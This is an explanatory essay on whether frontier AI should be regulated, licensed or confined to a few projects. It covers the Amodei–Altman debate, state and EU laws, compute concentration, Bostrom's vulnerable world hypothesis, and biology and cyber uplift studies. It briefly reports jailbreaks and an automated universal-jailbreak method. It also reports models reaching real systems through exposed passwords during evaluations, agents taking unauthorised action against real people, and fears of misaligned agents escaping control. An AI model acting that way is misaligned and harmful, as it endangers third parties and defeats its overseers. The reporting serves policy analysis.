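# Should powerful AI be controlled or concentrated like other dual-use technologies? The arguments, the critics and the historical record

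## Dual-use technology and the controls proposed for AI

Governments restrict many technologies that can do serious harm as well as good. They control sales of enriched uranium and require laboratories to get permission to keep anthrax, and for decades the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Politicians, researchers and some AI companies now want comparable limits on the most capable AI systems. Some of them argue that powerful AI is too dangerous to make widely available, while their opponents object to letting only a few people or organizations control something so powerful.

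The heads of two leading AI companies took up these positions in the summer of 2026. In June, the Miami Herald reported, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that if tests by outsiders find unacceptable risks in a model, the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment". His main example was Mythos, his company's new model, which he thought a threat to banks and infrastructure in the wrong hands. In August Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a podcaster he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and nobody else would have a say. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, took this as a veiled reply to Amodei because Altman also complained about people so nervous about the risks that they would give up a lot of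 liberty for safety.

Neither Altman nor Amodei fits his side neatly. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that he responded favourably when Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the whole industry slow down. Both accept some rules, so a good deal depends on which rules apply and who would hold the technology under them.

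### What makes a technology dual-use

The term "dual-use" comes from export law, where it has a narrow meaning. CFG, a European think tank, bases its definition on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive goods. That definition covers items, including software and know-how, that have both civilian and military uses. Writers on AI usually use the term more broadly, for any technology that serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes, whoever uses it. The broader meaning suits AI better because many of the feared harms would come from criminals or from a system that escapes its operators, without any military involvement.

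The same centrifuge plant can enrich uranium for power reactors or for bombs. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily splits. A plant that raises this to the 3 to 5 per cent most power reactors need can, with further passes, raise it to the roughly 90 per cent that bomb designers want. In biology, knowledge itself is often dual-use. A virologist who learns which mutations let an animal virus spread between people can use the finding to watch for outbreaks and prepare vaccines, but somebody else can use it to make such a virus. Encryption, the computing example, is perhaps the purest case of dual use because the same mathematics hides bank transfers and criminals' messages.

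TDWI's *The Double-Edged Problem* (2026) groups AI with all three. The clearest example so far is software security, where attackers and defenders ask AI for the same thing and differ only in how they use the answer. AI systems can now find a huge range of flaws in important programs. According to Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), developers have to rely on AI to find and patch those flaws fast enough.

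### The measures, from mild to severe

Control here means any binding limit on who may build, hold, use or export a technology. Concentration means having few developers or holders, whether by design or as a side effect. The measures below are all forms of control, but only some of them concentrate the technology.

1. Disclosure: developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, as California already requires of the largest makers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).
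2. Audit: outsiders check the developer's work. Under a draft bill that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, large developers would undergo two audits a year, according to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*.
3. Developer licence: nobody may build frontier models until an authority permits it. This was Altman's request to the Senate, and his agency could also have taken a licence away.
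4. Approval before release: the permission attaches to each model. Amodei wants third parties to test for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and The Decoder reports that he compares the scheme to the inspection of aircraft.
5. Control of inputs: the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China.
6. Gated access: only selected users get the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).
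7. A single project: one supervised body builds frontier AI and nobody else may, on the pattern of the wartime Manhattan Project or of CERN, the shared European physics laboratory.
8. A ban: some current proposals would prohibit "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a ban on the related idea of self-improving AI would prohibit anything definite until somebody defines it.

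The order is approximate. For a developer in Shanghai, a chip embargo is much harsher than an approval scheme, but a developer in San Francisco would barely notice the embargo. Gated access is not control in the sense above when a company simply chooses its own customers.

One group of proposals from late 2026 doesn't fit easily on the list, because it limits how fast developers move rather than who can be a developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to host outside evaluators with the same access as employees and then, with government help, to agree on limits to the rate of progress. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had turned this into principles for legislation, while still rejecting a halt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text. Each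 company would stop at an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

In principle, pacing does not change the number of developers, but it may preserve their ranking. Amodei sees it as a benefit that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is likely to appeal more to those already ahead.

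The laws enacted so far are among the milder controls on the list. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for large frontier developers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, all three impose transparency duties, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires an independent audit. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that California's law had applied since January and that the New York and Illinois laws would take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

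The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This class includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Laws usually use this count, known as training compute, as a proxy for how powerful a model is. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). Even so, neither the EU nor any of the three states requires developers to obtain a licence or wait for approval before releasing a model.

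### Which controls reduce the number of developers

A single project is meant to concentrate AI development in one developer, and a ban is meant to end whatever development it covers. Export controls on chips are meant to reduce the number of capable developers abroad, and they do not change the number at home.

Whether licences and approvals concentrate an industry depends on the details of the rules. A licence open to everyone who meets a standard doesn't limit the number of firms, just as any number of firms can build aircraft that pass inspection. But meeting a standard costs money, much of the cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one, and an authority can issue fewer licences than there are qualified applicants. Disclosure and audit requirements raise the same concern to a lesser degree, and lawmakers can address much of it by exempting small firms, as the three states do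 by writing their laws for large developers.

Gated access reduces the number of people who hold or use a model but does not directly affect the number of companies that make one. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, a single developer can supply an unlimited number of holders. Restrictions on open weights therefore became a dispute about concentration. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies urged US policymakers not to restrict such models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). They argued that "premature restrictions" would undermine competition and push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). TechRadar found that OpenAI also signed the appeal.

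Anthropic did not ask for a ban either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wants the same safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. However, CFG's *Beyond the binary* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can contain them, and others can retrain the model to get round its safeguards. The same model might therefore pass a test if it runs only on its developer's servers but fail if anyone can download it.

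Governments can also act on concentration directly, without changing safety rules. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, asks them to define how much concentration they will accept in each part of the AI industry, and to state when companies may coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

### Why so few companies build frontier AI already

Cost explains most of today's concentration in AI, which no regulator produced. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half its revenue, and had committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure. A week later, Fortune reported that a further filing put Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion. OpenAI's president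 has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the figure for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The final training run seems to account for a small part of Anthropic's spending. Kaplan states that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, a million of them perform 10^26 operations in roughly three days. Most of the money must go to other things, presumably the experiments that come before a run and serving customers afterwards. A newcomer might be able to pay for the final run but still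 lack what Anthropic has learned from years of experiments.

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose count misses some owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use; Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assigns virtually all of them to their cloud partners. Forlini points out that Anthropic's three main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors. Model development and chip ownership are therefore both concentrated, and a rule aimed at the first could leave the second unchanged.

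At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most AI compute probably used less than half of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent, and their share is growing. Epoch AI gives an illustration, which it calls naive, in which two companies start with 20 per cent, increase their compute a third faster than the world as a whole, and hold about 80 per cent within five years.

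The evidence on talent is thinner. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to recruit top researchers by offering them enormous pay and delivering soup to them by hand. This suggests that he thought very few people could do the work, and that money can persuade those people to change employers.

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An earlier CNAS report forecast that rising costs would leave an oligopoly at the frontier, while the cost of training a model of any fixed ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Chatham House goes further and argues that it will become harder for one or two actors to dominate the industry at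 all. Many developers can therefore match what the few companies at the frontier could do a year earlier, so a control that relies on there being few developers has to work before the others catch up.

### Where the positions part

Disagreements about these measures involve four separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Altman, for instance, accepts that AI might escape human control but still objects to centralising it.

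Amodei and Lorica differ on how great the danger is. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Lorica considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and would by default apply existing law industry by industry.

Writers on AI control also disagree about whether it can work. Many proposals start with chips because chips can be counted. But the day after Kaplan's figures came out, backslashN (2026) raised the worry in *backslashN's Shortform* that if a frontier model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, developers may be able to train dangerous systems on clusters so small that nobody is monitoring them. A reply pointed out that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, and that the strongest may well have used more.

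Another question is who would hold the control. Karpf agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but argues that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the man whose company is winning. Government control has its own risk. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, pseudonym, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and only about 8 percentage points come from the leader of an AI company acting without one. The author acknowledges that these are gut estimates, but they count against the assumption that public control is the safe option.

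Finally, companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted on the day of Amodei's June essay that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance, and they did. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his plan to a drug company writing the approval rules for generic copies of its own medicines. On the other side, Nvidia, which signed the July letter, sells chips to the people who run open models.

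## The case for controlling powerful AI before it does harm

Supporters of early control argue that a future AI catastrophe is likely enough to matter and that rules written afterwards would come too late. The most general form of the argument predates today's AI models and concerns technology as a whole.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, not care. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If physics had allowed a nuclear explosion from a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery, any inventive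 science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have eliminated those materials.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make it easy or tempting to devastate civilisation.
2. Nobody can un-invent such a capability, and secrecy fails because other people rediscover it.
3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group, no global body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.
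4. Devastation is therefore extremely likely, unless the world leaves that condition.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

Bostrom treats it as an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The point about motives is stronger because there are so many people. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and can't be deterred, which in a world of 8 billion means more than 8,000 people. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need thousands of willing users to ruin civilisation or just one. If the number needed could lie anywhere across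 three to six powers of ten, a factor of two covers only about 5 to 10 per cent of that range.

He also considers three dangers besides easy destruction. A technology might give governments an advantage in striking first, as nuclear weapons would have done if each side could have found and sunk the other's submarines. It might give millions of people a reason to do small harms that add up to a disaster, as would happen if global warming were far more severe. Or it might have a danger that its inventors have overlooked. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

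AI could fit several of these descriptions. Bostrom himself lists it among the technologies that might make a first strike advantageous. A model that taught novices to make a pathogen would make mass destruction easy, and a model that escaped its operators' control could be a danger that people had overlooked.

Waiting until a specific danger comes into view may leave too little time to act. Bostrom points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted for decades that they might annihilate each other and still achieved only limited disarmament. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within a week of its publication. He also suggests narrower measures that don't require a new world order, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. Governments could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored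 firms that make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. AI companies do something similar when they run a model on their own servers and keep its weights to themselves. Such an arrangement would concentrate the technology as well as control it.

### The 2023 argument for regulating frontier models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the case for controlling AI in particular. At the time, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and they thought that no model in use yet posed the severe risks they had in mind. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which the rules would have covered. They based their argument on three problems, and later evidence bears on all of them.

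Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to arrive suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers disputed this, but they also had separate evidence. Long after a developer had finished testing a model, users found that asking it to reason step by step made it much more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has since found that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power on a task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that skill at cyberattack increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which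 would mean that a developer could produce it unintentionally.

Models are also hard to deploy safely. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the training. Because the models are dual-use, a harmful request can look just like a harmless one. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

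Finally, models spread. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Other groups took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The delay now seems to be shorter. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in ability as quickly.

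Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers report what they were building, and enforce the standards through a supervisory authority or licences. They wanted the rules to apply during development as well as at release, because thieves can steal a model before its release. They also accepted that nearly every attempt to prevent bad uses hinders good ones too, a point that supporters of control sometimes pass over.

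### Why liability may not be enough

The usual alternative to regulating in advance is liability. Victims sue after they are harmed, and the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. This works badly when the damages would exceed everything the company owns.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected cost to society is $20 billion. A court can't take more than the developer has, so the developer's own expected loss is 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If a $10 billion precaution would remove the risk entirely, buying it would make society $10 billion better off but the developer $5 billion worse off, so a developer that cares only about its own money won't buy it.

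Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The same company would take sensible precautions against a possible harm of $100 billion, because a court could make it pay the whole sum. A start-up worth $1 billion would face an expected loss of only $10 million from the $2 trillion disaster, so liability restrains developers with few assets the least. Compulsory insurance would solve the problem only if an insurer could pay out $2 trillion, and none has anything like that much. Such an insurer would charge about $20 billion for full cover, and the developer would save money by removing the risk instead.

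Liability also requires a victim to show which model did the damage. That is hard if the attacker used several models or a stolen copy. After devastation on Bostrom's scale, there might be no working court in which to sue. Requiring every developer to buy the precaution would close the gap in the example without reducing the number of developers.

### Evidence from biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps people make viruses comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do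 the tasks or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, and gave the other 77 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them, but it almost certainly did not turn them into competent virologists.

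The intermediate results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a wide margin of error. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

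AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

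The two studies are compatible. AI had become very good at the reading and planning involved in biology, but novices still struggled with the work that needs practical skill. How dangerous that is depends on which of these holds would-be attackers back. The laboratory trial is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so its result is not a reliable measure of the current risk.

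### Evidence from simulated cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is stronger and more recent. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get when it attacks them without help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

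The institute spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The Last Ones contained a route that the designers had planted for attackers to find. Zero Energy had none, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported on 1 December that both of these OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

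| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that they had expected the network to hold out for a lot longer.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter most, since a competent one might well notice an intruder in 15 hours. The missing safeguards matter when judging the risk from a member of the public with a subscription, but much less for a thief with a copy of the weights.

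Real products have also proved harder than the simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy challenges, 30 per cent on the medium ones and 39 per cent on the hard ones. These rates were at least double GPT-5.6 Sol's, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

The trend is still a strong reason to take precautions early. The institute also tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the institute's projections.

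OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level of danger in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI still put the model on sale in November, with safeguards, and the European and state laws did not require it to get approval first. Supporters of control see this as a gap in the law, because the company that built the model also decided whether its own safeguards were good enough.

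Real-world damage has so far been more ordinary. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the early summer, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen such a rise since September. The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to exploit weaknesses that were already well known. The marginal risk, meaning the harm that AI adds to what existing tools allow, is therefore debatable. Controls that covered only the most advanced closed models would have missed much of this activity.

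Some incidents happened before release. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Agents that the AI Security Institute was testing also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An inspector who first sees a model just before its release would be too late to prevent such an accident.

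### What supporters propose

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers the most detailed scheme, which begins before training. Developers would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models grew more capable, developers would have to submit a structured argument that each run was acceptably safe, much as nuclear power plant operators do, and eventually a regulator would have to approve the run. Developers would also have to meet a set standard for protecting their models against theft. Auditors would check that nobody was training in secret. One method is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. After training, independent testers would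 examine the model, and the regulator could refuse its release or demand more safeguards. A company that refused to take part would be unable to accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

Belfield would extend the scheme abroad with institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and inspect for compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any country whose domestic rules the agency had not certified. The agreement would start with a registry of uniquely numbered chips, and add random audits and, later, built-in security features. Belfield also describes a joint project between the United States and its allies to train frontier models, but the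 other institutions don't depend on it.

Belfield assumes frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power, and he concedes his scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms changed that. Speed is another difficulty. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also compares AI's worst risks to nuclear ones, but doubts that treaties can keep up with something that spreads as fast as software. Belfield says the institutions he proposes might take decades to build.

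Amodei's position in January 2026 was much milder. In an essay summarised by Frazier (2026) in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, he asked governments to start from evidence, admit uncertainty, "intervene as surgically as possible" and exempt small companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. He criticised people who had called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He wanted rules mainly where companies lack a commercial reason to act, for example to disclose how they train their models. By June he was asking for a government power to block dangerous models. The change is at least consistent with his principle of starting from evidence, because Mythos had appeared in the meantime.

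The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems that already exist. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

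On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something between a ban and a licence. The Next Web reported that they want AI companies to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate for the next stage. They suggested perplexity, another form of Pachocki's pretraining loss, as the measure. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Altman's view of the danger is therefore close to Amodei's, though an agreement among companies would give governments less say than Belfield's regulator would.

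### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The 1 per cent in the liability example is invented, and expert estimates rest largely on judgement. Frazier complains that legislators already impose AI rules with little or no empirical grounding.

Supporters can reply that a decision often needs only a rough probability. In the example, the $10 billion precaution is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent, because 0.005 × $2 trillion is $10 billion. People who put the chance at 1 per cent or 5 per cent should therefore want it, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should not. Lorica, who considers the odds of catastrophe fairly low, might be that person. The example also assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it removed only half the risk, it would only break even at a 1 per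 cent chance.

The objection therefore rules out some proposals but not others. Testing and incident reports impose little burden and would replace some of the guesses with measurements, so they are worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. A pause or a ban needs much better evidence because it would delay the benefits of AI for everybody. The hacking tests supply part of that evidence by showing what a model can do under stated conditions, but they don't measure how often anybody will use it to cause a disaster.

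### The objection that the argument would justify intolerable surveillance

Bostrom argues that to stop every individual from using an easy weapon of mass destruction, a state might have to make everybody wear a "freedom tag", a device round the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they came in and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He admits that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

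Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends this. In the discussion under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical reply to Bostrom, the essay's author maintains that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance if black balls of this kind exist. Bostrom does write that civilisation would need such surveillance to have a general defence against them. But he declines to judge whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and says only that the case for it gets stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

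For AI, supporters of control have a better reply than his, which is that early control is a way to avoid mass surveillance. A government needs to watch everybody only once everybody has the dangerous capability. While it remains in a few data centres, inspectors can watch those instead, and checks like the ones Belfield describes needn't reveal what anyone is computing.

The reply holds only while the capability stays in those data centres. If open models catch up within four to seven months, a government determined to prevent every misuse would have to monitor the people who download them. Someone who finds that intolerable can still support inspections of data centres, but must accept that some misuse will get through and that other defences will have to deal with it.

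## The case for confining AI development to one or a few projects, and the case against

Because inspectors can watch a few data centres more easily than many, some writers conclude that only one or a few organisations should build frontier AI. This goes further than licensing, since any number of companies can hold a licence. Supporters expect less racing between developers, better protection against theft and fewer chances of a fatal mistake. Opponents worry about what the people running such a project could do with it.

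### Who would run the project

The national version copies the Manhattan Project, in which the US government built the atomic bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people can. The commission wanted the United States to reach AGI first, and any fall in the number of developers would have been a side effect. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise that found such a project infeasible, given the administration's view of the government's role in the economy.

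Belfield proposes that the United States share the work with its allies and with AI companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which several countries pay, a private contractor leads and the US gets the most benefit, though he notes that the programme is notorious for overruns. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot and expand if it went well. Other frontier developers would join later, partly because chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership by then. Allies could object or leave, but the US government would probably make the final decisions.

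He compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These are one researcher's judgements, and he puts his own proposal last for feasibility.

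Others want an international body, an idea that goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946 for atomic energy. CERN is the usual model, but Belfield thinks it fits AI badly because particle physics has few military uses, so rival states can share it. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, warns that "CERN for AI" could describe projects with very different outcomes. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, prefers Intelsat as a model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Several countries founded Intelsat to own a global satellite communications system. Member countries of the proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

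Some joint projects would increase the number of AI developers. Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* describes a blueprint for mid-sized economies that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, helped write. Such countries have a reason to want their own project because, as Leicht observes in *The Moonshot*, the rest of the world can now lose access to frontier AI as a side effect of American domestic policy.

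Public ownership doesn't have to limit the number of developers. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee their research as it oversees research at the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. They mainly want AI to serve the public instead of shareholders, and they expect some private laboratories might survive.

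The mildest version of confinement leaves development to a few licensed firms. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes keeping development in one or more corporations, under a government-set framework, and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. Wide shareholding spreads the profits, but it doesn't by itself give shareholders much say over what a model does.

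### Fewer rivals and fewer fatal errors

A company that fears losing a race may skimp on testing. A single project would have no domestic competitor to take its customers if it stopped to fix a problem.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that merging Western projects would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments can use regulation to slow several companies down. Competitors also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research.

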